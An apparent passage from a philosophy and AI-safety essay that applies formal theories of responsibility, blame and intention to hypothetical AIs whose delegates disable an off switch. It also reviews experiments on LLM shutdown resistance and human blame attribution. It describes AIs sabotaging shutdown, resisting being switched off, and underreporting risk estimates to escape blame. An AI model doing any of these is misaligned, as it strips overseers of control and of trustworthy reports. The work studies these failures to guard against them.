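All three figures fall as the AI becomes surer that the other agent will act. Beckers illustrates this with two assassins who both shoot, one known to be reliable and the other known almost never to go through with it. The reliable assassin bears more responsibility because he expected to be the only one shooting. Beckers reports some support for this in a study by Kirfel and Lagnado. When either act was enough for the outcome, people held someone who acted as usual more responsible than someone who acted out of character. When the outcome needed both acts, the judgments reversed, as Beckers's measure also predicts.

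### Two AIs, each sure of the other

A measure of blame can fall as q rises without reaching 0. Suppose each of two AIs creates a delegate that it knows to be a saboteur (p = 1), and each is certain that the other will do the same (q = 1). Both delegates disable the switch. Each AI has degree of blame 1/2 and Beckers's degree α, but its blameworthiness is 0 because it expected the shutdown to fail whatever it did.

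Beckers makes this objection with two assassins, and uses a highly trained firing squad for readers who doubt that anyone could be so certain. If every member of the squad is sure that the others will hit, no member raises the probability of death, so nobody would be responsible for it. Beckers calls this unacceptable and cites Fischer and Ravizza, who also concluded that an agent can be responsible for an outcome it knew was inevitable, if it chose to cause it. The second clause of Beckers's definition is meant for such cases. Here, either AI could have reduced its chance of causing the failure from 1 to 0 by creating no delegate, without making the failure more likely.

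Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call an outcome like this a responsibility gap, in which somebody has violated a rule but no individual could have prevented the violation by acting differently. Whether a gap exists depends on what the agents could have done, so two simultaneous saboteurs create one whatever they believed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the score of 0 with an election in which Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. If Jones's vote could not have made any difference, it seems reasonable not to blame him for the result. They add that nobody could be certain what the army would do, so in practice Jones's score would be above 0. Neither point helps much with the off switch. The example persuades partly because voting is innocent, and sabotage is not. An AI that is 99% sure the other saboteur will act has blameworthiness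 0.01, which few people would find much better than 0.

A better defence is that blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent who can pull a lever when six people are in danger. Five will die in any case, but pulling the lever reduces the sixth person's probability of death from 1 to 0.2. An agent who does nothing is blameworthy for the sixth death but not for the other five. In the same way, each AI is blameworthy for a different outcome, "my delegate disabled the switch". That outcome has probability p if the AI creates the delegate and 0 otherwise, so the AI's blameworthiness for it is p, whatever q is.

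Beckers multiplies this same quantity by α. In this model, his degree equals the AI's blameworthiness for the failed shutdown plus α times its blameworthiness for the sabotage. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, but it matters for a rule that mentions only failed shutdowns. Under such a rule, with blameworthiness as the measure, the two AIs would excuse each other. The developer can avoid this by also banning the creation of saboteurs, whether or not the shutdown would have worked.

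Replacing the AIs' beliefs with more reasonable ones does not obviously help. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a hundred fishermen who each expect at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and wipe out the stock. It seems wrong to call their beliefs unreasonable, since each of them predicted exactly what happened, and the same goes for the two AIs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find such low blame scores "somewhat disconcerting" and would blame the fishermen as a group, but the group's blame would still have to be divided.

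Beckers's clause also has a weakness, because it applies only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose that a second saboteur, which never fails, will act if and only if the AI gives no order. If the AI's own delegate never fails either, the shutdown is certain to fail both ways, the clause applies, and an AI that gives the order is responsible. Now suppose that the delegate fails one time in a hundred. Giving the order lowers the probability that the shutdown fails from 1 to 0.99, so refusing has neither advantage, and the AI is not responsible at all, although its degree of blame falls only from 1 to 0.99. An AI that gave the order to gain that 1% chance of a successful shutdown might deserve to be excused, but an AI that wanted the shutdown to fail would be excused too, unless a separate test of intention ruled that out.

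### Vetting the delegate

So far the AI could only choose whether to create the delegate. Usually it could also have vetted the design first. Suppose vetting would have cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, with q still at 0.5. Suppose also that creating the delegate without vetting takes 0 units of time and effort, vetting it first takes 10, and doing the job with no delegate takes 80.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reduce blameworthiness when the better alternative was expensive. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and we do not usually blame Bob for letting Tom die. Their formula for an alternative is:

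blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

N must be larger than the highest cost, and the larger it is, the less costs count. If the alternative was no dearer than the act, the reduction disappears. With N = 100:

| Alternative | δ | Extra cost | Cost factor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet the delegate first | (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.075 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.0675 |
| Create no delegate | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

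The AI's blameworthiness is the larger figure, 0.0675. Creating no delegate would have been safer, but the AI would have had to give up too much for that to be expected. The AI is to blame mainly for not vetting the delegate, as most people would also say.

Whether the AI is more to blame for not vetting its delegate or for creating one at all depends on N. The two degrees of blame are equal at N = 290, and above that the AI is to blame mainly for creating the delegate. At N = 1,000, they are about 0.074 for not vetting and 0.092 for creating the delegate. As N rises, the first barely changes, because vetting would have been only a small burden, while the second rises steeply. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not fix N, which they expect to vary with the situation. A developer who sets N is in effect deciding how much an AI should give up to protect its off switch.

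If the AI vets the delegate and the delegate still turns out to be a saboteur, the only safer alternative was to create none. Then δ = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, the extra cost is 80 − 10 = 70, and blameworthiness is 0.025 × 0.3 = 0.0075. This is a ninth of the blameworthiness of the AI that skipped the check, although both created a saboteur and have the same degree of responsibility, so verdict 5 holds.

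The other measures also fall when the AI vets its delegate, but by the same amount whether vetting takes a minute or a year. The degree of blame falls from 0.15 to 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375, and Beckers's degree falls from 0.10 + 0.2α to 0.025 + 0.05α. Neither measure identifies the failure to vet as what went wrong. Adding a variable for whether the AI vets shows this for blame. If vetting would catch three faults in four, which is what cutting p from 0.2 to 0.05 amounts to, then skipping the check has degree of blame 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125. Creating the delegate still has degree 0.15, so the AI would be more to blame for using a delegate than for not checking it.

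Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left alternative actions out of their measure, and that moral questions require considering them. Beckers leaves costs to a later theory of blame and praise, and his degree of responsibility always compares the AI with the safest alternative, whatever its cost. Braham and Van Hees can account for cost through the word "reasonable". An option that costs too much does not count as an alternative, but the cost of a reasonable option does not reduce responsibility. If working without a delegate is not a reasonable opportunity, it is excluded, and vetting the delegate remains as an alternative.

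### Whose costs count

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the cost of an act by the agent's own utility function, restricted to variables that describe burdens of the act, such as effort, delay or danger. This seems fair for a person, but it means that an AI's objective can both cause the trouble and excuse it. Suppose an AI cares so much about finishing early that, under its own utility function, vetting costs 90 and doing without a delegate costs 95. Its blameworthiness is then the larger of 0.075 × 0.1 = 0.0075 and 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. Caring too much about speed has lowered its score from 0.0675 to 0.0075, the same as an AI that did the check.

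The example of Bob and Tom raises a worse possibility. If the cost of giving up one's life can excuse an agent, an AI whose objective treats being switched off as a kind of death could count its own shutdown as a cost of leaving the switch alone. It would then be less blameworthy for preventing a shutdown the more strongly it resisted one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave part of the choice of cost variables to the modeller, who can therefore exclude the AI's own shutdown as a cost, and should do so for a shutdown rule.

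The obvious alternative is to count what the safer course would have cost the operators. Friedenberg and Halpern allow this, since their cost function may be society's or a particular agent's, as long as whoever applies the definition states which. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) go further in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, which studies systems where an AI makes some decisions and passes others to a human. They discount the blame for extra errors according to the expected cost of a decision under each arrangement, so they count savings to the whole system rather than the AI's preferences. For a delegate that skipped vetting, the operators' costs would be the extra hours and computing time. Operators might also accept a week's delay to keep the switch working, in which case 80 was too high a cost to assign to doing without a delegate.

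### Whose estimate counts

Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Suppose that the AI sincerely put the chance of a faulty design at 0.01, while a reasonable assessor with the same information would have said 0.2. All three measures are proportional to p, so the choice of estimate changes each of them by a factor of 20:

| With q = 0.5 | AI's own estimate, p = 0.01 | Reasonable estimate, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
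| Degree of blame | 0.0075 | 0.15 |
| Blameworthiness, before costs | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Beckers's degree, if the AI caused the failure | 0.005 + 0.01α | 0.10 + 0.2α |

The choice of probability estimate matters far more here than the choice of measure. Beckers uses the agent's own probabilities from before the act. Chockler and Halpern's formula can use either those or the probabilities the agent should have had. In their example, a doctor's patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know of the danger, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have known, since the medical literature documents the risk, and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His blame is high by the beliefs he would then have had.

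Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are stricter in such cases. They would not use the beliefs of a doctor too lazy to read the warnings, or of a driver who thinks it safe to drive after several beers. Their formula, though, works with any probabilities the assessor finds appropriate, and they admit that people will disagree about what probabilities a reasonable person would have. For a delegate, test results may be better evidence than opinion. If 20 of 100 delegates from the same source sabotaged a mock switch in tests, a sabotage probability of 0.2 is defensible, but 0.01 is not.

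Recent work on AI agents leans towards using the reasonable estimate. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) judges each party by what it knew or should reasonably have known, so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skimping on safety assessment. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) makes the choice depend on the kind of fault alleged. A model based on intention and culpability requires actual knowledge of the facts, while one based on risk and negligence requires that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable.

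That division makes sense for delegates. If the AI privately thought the delegate was 90% likely to be a saboteur, the reasonable estimate of 0.2 would understate its fault, so the assessor should use the AI's own estimate. If the AI thought the chance was only 1%, the reasonable estimate is the better guide. An assessor who had both estimates could use the higher one. But the AI's own estimate is hard to verify, and an AI judged on the estimate it reports has a reason to report a low one.

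Another way to deal with careless ignorance is to look for an earlier fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this "tracing": someone who does not meet the conditions for responsibility when they act may have met them at a suitable earlier time. Suppose the AI chose not to read a test report at nine o'clock, then created the delegate at noon, sincerely estimating p = 0.01. It is nearly blameless if judged by its beliefs at noon, but tracing locates its failure to vet the delegate at nine. Tracing still depends on what the AI believed at nine, however. If it was already sure that test reports never contain anything important, tracing finds no earlier fault, and only a standard of reasonable belief will find one.

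Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's use of the reasonable standard bears on the two AIs that were sure of each other. In their setting, an AI should pass a decision to a human when it is unsure. If it decides alone and gets the answer wrong, they hold it responsible, together with whoever designed the mechanism for passing decisions on, even when the human would have made the same mistake. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but argue that the AI should always act as though asking could help.

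The equivalent rule for shutdown would require every AI to act as though the switch might otherwise work, and so never to use q = 1. If the rule set q at 0.5, the two AIs with known saboteurs would each have blameworthiness 0.5 instead of 0. But their blame would then be based on a probability that was wrong on this occasion. That may be acceptable in a standard meant to make AIs behave well in general, but it seems less suitable for measuring how much each AI is to blame for this failure.

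An observer can also estimate the AI's responsibility after the event. Chockler and Halpern note that legal theories have considered three kinds of belief relevant: what the agent believed, what it should have believed, and what it would believe afterwards. In the example, the shutdown fails with probability 0.6. An AI that learns only that the shutdown failed should raise its probability that the delegate was a saboteur from 0.2 to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3. Its expected degree of responsibility rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. If it then learns that the delegate disabled the switch, but not whether another agent did too, its expected degree of responsibility is 0.75. These numbers are useful to an investigator but a poor guide to fault, because the AI had none of this evidence when it acted.

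### When the delegate turns out to be harmless

Suppose the investigation finds that the delegate never touched the switch and the other agent disabled it, so U = 0 and O = 1.

| With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 | The delegate disabled the switch | The delegate was harmless and another agent did it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1, or 1/2 if the other agent did too | 0 |
| Degree of blame | 0.15 | 0.15 |
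| Blameworthiness, before costs | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Beckers's degree | 0.10 + 0.2α | 0 |

Blame and blameworthiness stay the same, because they depend only on what the AI believed before it acted. Beckers's degree of responsibility drops to 0, because he requires causation and the AI caused nothing.

Under Verdict 3, an AI whose delegate left its key unused did not cause the failure but was still at fault. No single number in the table captures both points. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and blameworthiness as separate ingredients of moral responsibility. Causation depends on what happened, and blameworthiness on what could be expected at the time of the choice. They do not say how to combine the two. For this AI they would report blameworthiness of 0.10 and no causation, which matches the verdict. Beckers would report no responsibility for the failure, but he allows that an act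 can be blameworthy even when it causes nothing, as with an assassin whose bullet misses because the victim has already fallen.

A separate score for the act matters more when nothing goes wrong. In the example, there is a 40% chance that both agents are harmless and the shutdown works. In that case, an AI that created an unvetted delegate still took the same risk as one whose delegate disabled the switch. Blame and blameworthiness reflect this risk, at 0.15 and 0.10, before anybody presses the button, so an inspector can use them to find careless AIs before a shutdown fails. Beckers's degree can't be used this way because it is 0 until a shutdown has failed.

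## Whether the AI intended the shutdown to fail

Neither blame nor blameworthiness depends on what the AI was trying to achieve. Suppose two AIs each create a delegate that they know will disable the off switch. The first needs the delegate for another job and puts up with the sabotage, while the second wants the sabotage. If nobody else threatens the switch, each AI has raised the probability of a failed shutdown from 0 to 1, so their blameworthiness is the same before accounting for what each would give up by not creating the delegate. Most people would still judge the second AI more harshly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately, as a third component of moral responsibility.

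### Fixing the outcome in advance

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act been unable to affect that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would not want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends her watering to make them grow.

To make this exact, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent has a utility function, which gives a number to each possible result, and that it chooses the act with the highest expected utility. We fix some outcomes at the values the act would give them, and check whether an alternative now does as well as the act. The agent intends to affect an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

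- With every outcome in the set fixed, some alternative has an expected utility at least as high as the act's.
- No smaller part of the set has this effect.

The definition needs sets because an agent can have several reasons, each strong enough alone. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. He loses his reason only if both deaths are fixed, so he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, fixing that death would be enough, and the second condition would keep Sibella's death out of the set.

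An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result that occurs. Suppose an AI sends a delegate to repair a faulty off switch, and the delegate permanently breaks it. The AI intended to affect whether the shutdown works, but it did not intend the failure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of an outcome variable only if the agent thought that value possible and no other possible value was better for the agent. In the cases below, the delegate is certain to disable the switch, so this requirement makes no difference.

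### One delegate, three AIs

Each of three AIs creates the same delegate at a cost of 1, knowing that it will disable the switch. This is the creation case with the faulty design in the background, so D = C and F = D. Let Y = 1 mean that a task worth 10 gets done. The AIs differ in what the task depends on and in what they value:

- For the first AI, the delegate does the task and disables the switch as a side effect. Y = C, and the AI's utility is 10Y − C.
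- For the second, the task gets done only if the system keeps running, and the delegate exists to ensure that. Y = F, and the utility is again 10Y − C.
- For the third, the delegate does the task, as for the first AI, but the AI also values continued running at s. Y = C, and the utility is 10Y + sF − C.

The only alternative for now is to create no delegate. The table gives each AI's utility, with s = 0.5 and s = 3 as example values for the third AI.

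| | First AI | Second AI | Third AI, s = 0.5 | Third AI, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the delegate | 9 | 9 | 9.5 | 12 |
| No delegate, nothing fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No delegate, failure fixed (F = 1) | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 3 |
| No delegate, task fixed (Y = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No delegate, both fixed | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 13 |
| Does the AI intend the failure? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

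The first AI would still need the delegate for the task even if the shutdown were certain to fail. It would have no use for the delegate if the task were guaranteed to get done, so it intends only to get the task done.

If the shutdown is guaranteed to fail, the second AI does better without the delegate, because the system keeps running, the task gets done, and the AI saves the delegate's cost. The AI therefore intends the failure as a means. By the same calculation, it also intends the delegate's sabotage (D = 1). In a similar example from Ward and colleagues, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off, and it intends every necessary step in its plan, including the resistance.

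Creating the delegate gives the third AI 9 + s. If only the failure is fixed, going without the delegate gives it s, which is always less than 9 + s. If only the task is fixed, going without the delegate gives it 10, which is at least 9 + s when s ≤ 1. If s is greater than 1, both outcomes must be fixed to remove the AI's reason for creating the delegate, so the minimal set includes the failure. The third AI therefore intends the failure only if s exceeds 1.

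### A mild preference for running

An AI with s = 0.5 would rather not be shut down. If using a harmless delegate and using a saboteur reduced its utility by the same amount, it would choose the saboteur. But under the test, this preference is not an intention, because avoiding shutdown adds only 0.5 to the AI's utility, which is less than the 1 it loses by using the delegate.

The threshold of 1 is the utility the AI loses by creating the delegate. If it lost only 0.1, the same AI would intend the failure, since it would then create the delegate just to keep running. It is odd that reducing this loss should turn a side effect into an intended result. Crossing the threshold also does not mean that the AI's preference for running changed what it did. With s = 3, the AI intends the failure, but it would have created the delegate for the task even if it had not cared about running.

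The distinction matters to anyone who infers a model's intentions from its stated choices. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which makes small models choose between staying on and stopping, treats a choice to stay on as resembling self-preservation, but warns that it does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. The third AI with s = 0.5 would choose to stay on every time.

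### Which alternatives to compare

Whether the third AI intended the failure also depends on its alternatives. Suppose it could have created a safe delegate, which does the task for the same cost of 1 and leaves the switch alone. That option has a utility of 9. If the shutdown were certain to fail anyway, the safe delegate's utility would be 9 + s, the same as the saboteur's, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the saboteur. The AI therefore intends the failure for any s above 0.

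Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives, called the reference set. They suggest including the default, which is often to do nothing, and sometimes the choice that society considers moral. In their example, someone saves George rather than both Tom and Jim, because saving two people would ruin his new shoes. If the only alternative in the reference set is doing nothing, he intends only to save George, but if the set includes saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to protect his shoes. Similarly, a developer has good reason to include the safe delegate in the reference set.

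| Alternatives in the reference set | The third AI intends, with s = 0.5 | The third AI intends, with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No delegate | The task | The task and the failure |
| Safe delegate | The failure | The failure |
| Both | The task and the failure | The failure |

In the middle row, the task would have been done either way, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer the saboteur. The bottom right entry is harder to accept. An AI that values the task at 10 and running at 3 apparently intends only to keep running, because holding the shutdown failure fixed is enough to make the safe delegate as good as the saboteur. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same difficulty in their example of a philanthropist who funds schools and clinics, and they conclude that the reference set should not always contain every alternative.

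A small difference in price can hide the intention again. If the safe delegate costs 1.2, then with s = 0.5 and the failure fixed, choosing it yields 9.3, less than the saboteur's 9.5. The AI then no longer intends the failure, unless we also include the money spent among the outcomes we can fix. If we fix both, the two delegates tie, and the AI intends both to save money and to keep running. An auditor who leaves cost out of the outcomes could therefore clear an AI that chose the saboteur partly for its sabotage.

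### Means and side effects

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test their definition on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one before it reaches the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in the loop.

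The person who pulls the lever in the basic trolley case is like the first AI, because the man's death is a side effect that does nothing to save the five. In the loop case, the collision saves the five, much as continuing to run lets the second AI finish its task. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's result for the loop depends on how the model represents the collision and the death. With a separate variable for each, the person intends to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas with a single variable for both, the person intends the death. They think a single variable is appropriate when the person cannot even imagine the man surviving the collision.

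The second AI could offer the same defence, claiming that it intended only to keep running and that defeating the operators' order was a side effect. A model with separate variables for running and for defeating the order would support this claim. Our model rules it out because we defined F as the system running on after the operators press the button. That seems right for an AI that knows the operators will press, because it cannot keep running without defeating the order. If it thought they might never press, the defence would be more plausible.

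Splitting variables is sometimes necessary, however. Suppose the second AI also values running for its own sake, at 3. If the shutdown were certain to fail anyway, the AI would have no reason to use the delegate. It would still have a reason if only the task were certain to be finished, so in this model it does not intend to finish the task. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get a similar result for a student who wants both good grades and the job they lead to. In their model she intends the grades but not the job, and they correct this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment.

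Calling the sabotage a side effect does not excuse the first AI. Ward and colleagues note that their definition, like the test used here, covers what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Indirect intent covers side effects the agent knew were almost certain. Someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft indirectly intends to kill the passengers. The first AI knew what its delegate would do, so it would have indirect intent.

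To save a little effort, the AI with utility indifference wrote software that ignored the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt point out that indifference removes an AI's intention to influence the shutdown instruction. That AI would therefore not have broken a rule against directly intended failures, however much damage its software did.

### Outcomes the AI cannot change

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent cannot intend to cause an outcome that it is certain will happen whatever it does. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They exclude outcomes the agent cannot influence partly to correct Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which lets an agent intend to bring them about. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender system is rewarded when a user keeps watching,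 and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app on. Falling asleep is the best result for the system, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition counts it as intended, although the system cannot influence it.

The correction is sensible, but it also implies that when two AIs were each certain of the other's saboteur, neither intended to cause the failure. Their blameworthiness for it was already 0. An AI that valued only continued running would not have created a saboteur in this case, because doing so lowered its utility. If it created one anyway, it had some other reason or was not maximising this utility.

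### When nobody knows the utility function

We could work out what the three AIs intended because we wrote down their utilities, which nobody can do for a real system. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utility functions, and that maximising expected utility is not clearly the right rule for decisions. Language models fit this rule poorly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Carey and Everitt defined safe shutdown by behaviour partly because a behavioural test needs neither access to the system's internals nor the assumption that it maximises utility.

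Ward and colleagues apply the same approach to intention. The tester guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does, instead of calculating whether the agent would still have a reason to act. They prove that this test gives the same answers as their utility-based definition if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only for a strict gain.

The earlier table shows the predicted results for the three AIs. If the tester guarantees that the system will keep running, the second AI stops creating the delegate and the others still create it. If the tester instead guarantees that the task will be done, only the third AI with s = 3 still creates it. So one test is not enough to find every intention, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Ward and colleagues accept that testing them all is infeasible in practice.

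Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4. Told to make a user say "banana", the model steered the conversation towards the fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept trying when the user mentioned an apple. Another trial gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless.

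An off-switch test has the same weakness. Telling a model that its shutdown mechanism is already broken may remove its reason to sabotage the mechanism, but it also draws attention to shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that several sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task, some in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt. These models look most like the second AI, and a tester could check by guaranteeing that the task will be completed. But since wording alone can have a large effect on the behaviour, a single change after such a guarantee is weak evidence of intention.

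### Measuring goals from behaviour and from the inside

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a statistical method that doesn't rely on one comparison. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. If a mouse can move in two directions, it scores 0.19 for moving towards cheese 80% of the time and 0.69, the maximum, for always doing so. The method can search over many possible utility functions, so the tester doesn't need to know the right one. But the tester has to run different policies in the system's environment, and the method may miss a goal that involves an unmeasured variable.

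According to one of their theorems, if a decision can affect a final goal only through an intermediate outcome, the system looks at least as strongly directed at the intermediate outcome as at the goal. The second AI can affect its task only by continuing to run, so by this measure it looks at least as intent on running as on the task. That agrees with the verdict that it intends the failure, but the operators can't use the measure to tell whether removing the task would remove the resistance.

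Behaviour can also suggest goals that serve no purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. When they left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. An observer might infer that the model wanted the key, though the key was useless. They conclude that we also need to examine a model's internal representations, and from these they could partly decode the model's position, the goal's location and the planned moves.

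Finding a representation of the off switch inside an AI that created a saboteur would not establish that the AI created the saboteur because of the switch. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that a model could hold the relevant information and still act badly, and that editing its written reasoning redirected its preferences far more than editing one of its internal representations did.

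Others avoid the problem by looking for intention in people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that whoever set the goal is responsible, even when a system resists shutdown in ways nobody expected, and compares this to harm done by a child or a domesticated animal. This approach is easier to apply in court because it needs no theory of what the AI wants. The operators who gave the second AI its task, though, presumably wanted the off switch to work. We can trace the intention to finish the task back to them, but not the sabotage, which the AI chose as a means.

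## How people judge those who act through an intermediary

The five verdicts were assumptions about what people would ordinarily say. Psychologists and economists have tested some of them in experiments about murder for hire, hacked bank accounts and unfairly divided money. None of the experiments involves an off switch, so they are relevant only because in them, too, one party sets another to work and the second does the damage.

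### A user, an AI and a hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with online participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read a short story about hacked bank accounts and rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without it. The party that starts the chain of events is the instigator, and the party that does the hacking is the executor.

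In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack the bank. Participants rated causality at 80 for the AI and 42 for the user, and blame at 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

The second study divided about 160 people among three versions. In the low-agency version, the user orders the AI to hack the bank. The medium-agency version is the first study's story with a few details added. In the high-agency version, the user only mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI, which has come to value influence, goes after money on its own initiative. A third study, with 160 new participants, reversed the roles in the low and medium versions, so that the AI gives the instruction and a human does the hacking.

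| Story | Causality: instigator / executor | Blame: instigator / executor | Foreseeability: instigator / executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI does it (low) | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack (medium) | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| User mentions a need, AI chooses goal and means (high) | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 56 / 84 | 57 / 87 | 65 / 76 |
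| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 27 / 93 | 26 / 94 | 32 / 81 |

Participants thought the user had caused the crime more than the AI that carried it out when the user ordered it, but they thought the reverse when the AI chose the means. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Whenever both parties knew that the plan was to hack the bank, participants gave the human a higher causality rating than the AI, whether the human gave or followed the order. They rated an AI that followed the order at 62 for causality and a human who did the same at 84.

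Carro and Lagnado explain this by autonomy. A person can refuse an order, so someone who obeys seems to share the purpose behind it, whereas an AI under orders looks more like a tool. They did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

Their fifth study comes closest to an AI that works through a delegate. It split the AI into a language model, which planned the hacking, and a second program, which followed the model's directions step by step and made the transfers. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the second program's causality at 78, the language model's at 69 and the user's at 25. When the user had ordered the hacking, the ratings for the language model (52) and the second program (57) did not differ significantly.

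According to verdict 1, an AI that instructs a saboteur is as responsible as if it had disabled the switch itself. The medium-agency stories allow a rough test of this. Participants gave an AI that did everything itself a causality score of 80, and a separate group gave 69 to an AI that planned the crime and directed another program to commit it. The difference is significant but modest. The user's score fell more, from 51 to 25, although the user's request was the same in both stories.

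### Two people in the same chain

When both agents are human, people usually judge the one who carries out an act more harshly than the one who ordered it. Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, gave 90 people in the United Kingdom a story based loosely on a real murder case. Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, Ben attacks her, and she dies. Participants rated Ben higher than Adam for both causal responsibility (90 to 75) and blame (91 to 83).

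Participants could rate each man as responsible as they liked, and the two averages for causal responsibility add up to 165. This supports the part of verdict 1 that allows two parties to be fully responsible for one outcome. It also counts against dividing responsibility into shares of a fixed total, as the Shapley value does.

In the first story it was unclear whether Adam wanted Veronica dead or only hurt. A later study with 136 people removed this ambiguity by using four versions, in which each man either did or did not intend her death. When Adam told Ben to kill her, Adam scored 89 for causal responsibility and Ben 92, which was not a significant difference. When Adam told Ben only to "rough up" Veronica, Adam scored 80 and Ben 95. Ben's own intention did not affect how the two men compared.

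An AI that orders a delegate to disable its shutdown switch is like the Adam who ordered a killing, because the outcome is exactly what it asked for. Verdict 1 therefore holds for orders, at least between humans. It holds less well for an AI that builds a delegate for another job and tolerates the sabotage. However, a death pushes most scores close to 100, which leaves little room for differences.

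Cheung and colleagues also tested a longer chain, in which Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg and later dies in a fall caused by the injury. Ratings of causal responsibility fell for both men, though the effect was only just statistically significant and every average stayed above 75. Adding links to a chain leaves the degree of responsibility unchanged but reduces the Shapley share, and the drop in ratings lies between these two results.

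Neither team compared an instigator with somebody who did the same harm alone. *Dirty work, clean hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments on whether people judge harm less severely if the wrongdoer acts through others. Participants did so when they evaluated one case by itself, which favours intuitive judgment. When they evaluated the direct and indirect cases together, which favours reflection, the difference disappeared. Verdict 1 therefore describes people's considered judgments correctly, but not their first reactions.

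*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured responsibility through punishment rather than ratings, which are free to give. In its laboratory experiments, participants could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one, or delegate the choice to somebody else. Others could then punish, which showed whom they held responsible. Delegating shifted responsibility away from the person who delegated, and avoiding punishment could be a strong motive for delegating. A simple measure of responsibility predicted the punishments better than people's dislike of unequal outcomes did.

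Here the delegate was free to choose the fair division. The comparable AI hands over a decision about the switch without saying what it wants. If people judge that case the same way, they would hold the AI much less responsible than it is under verdict 1.

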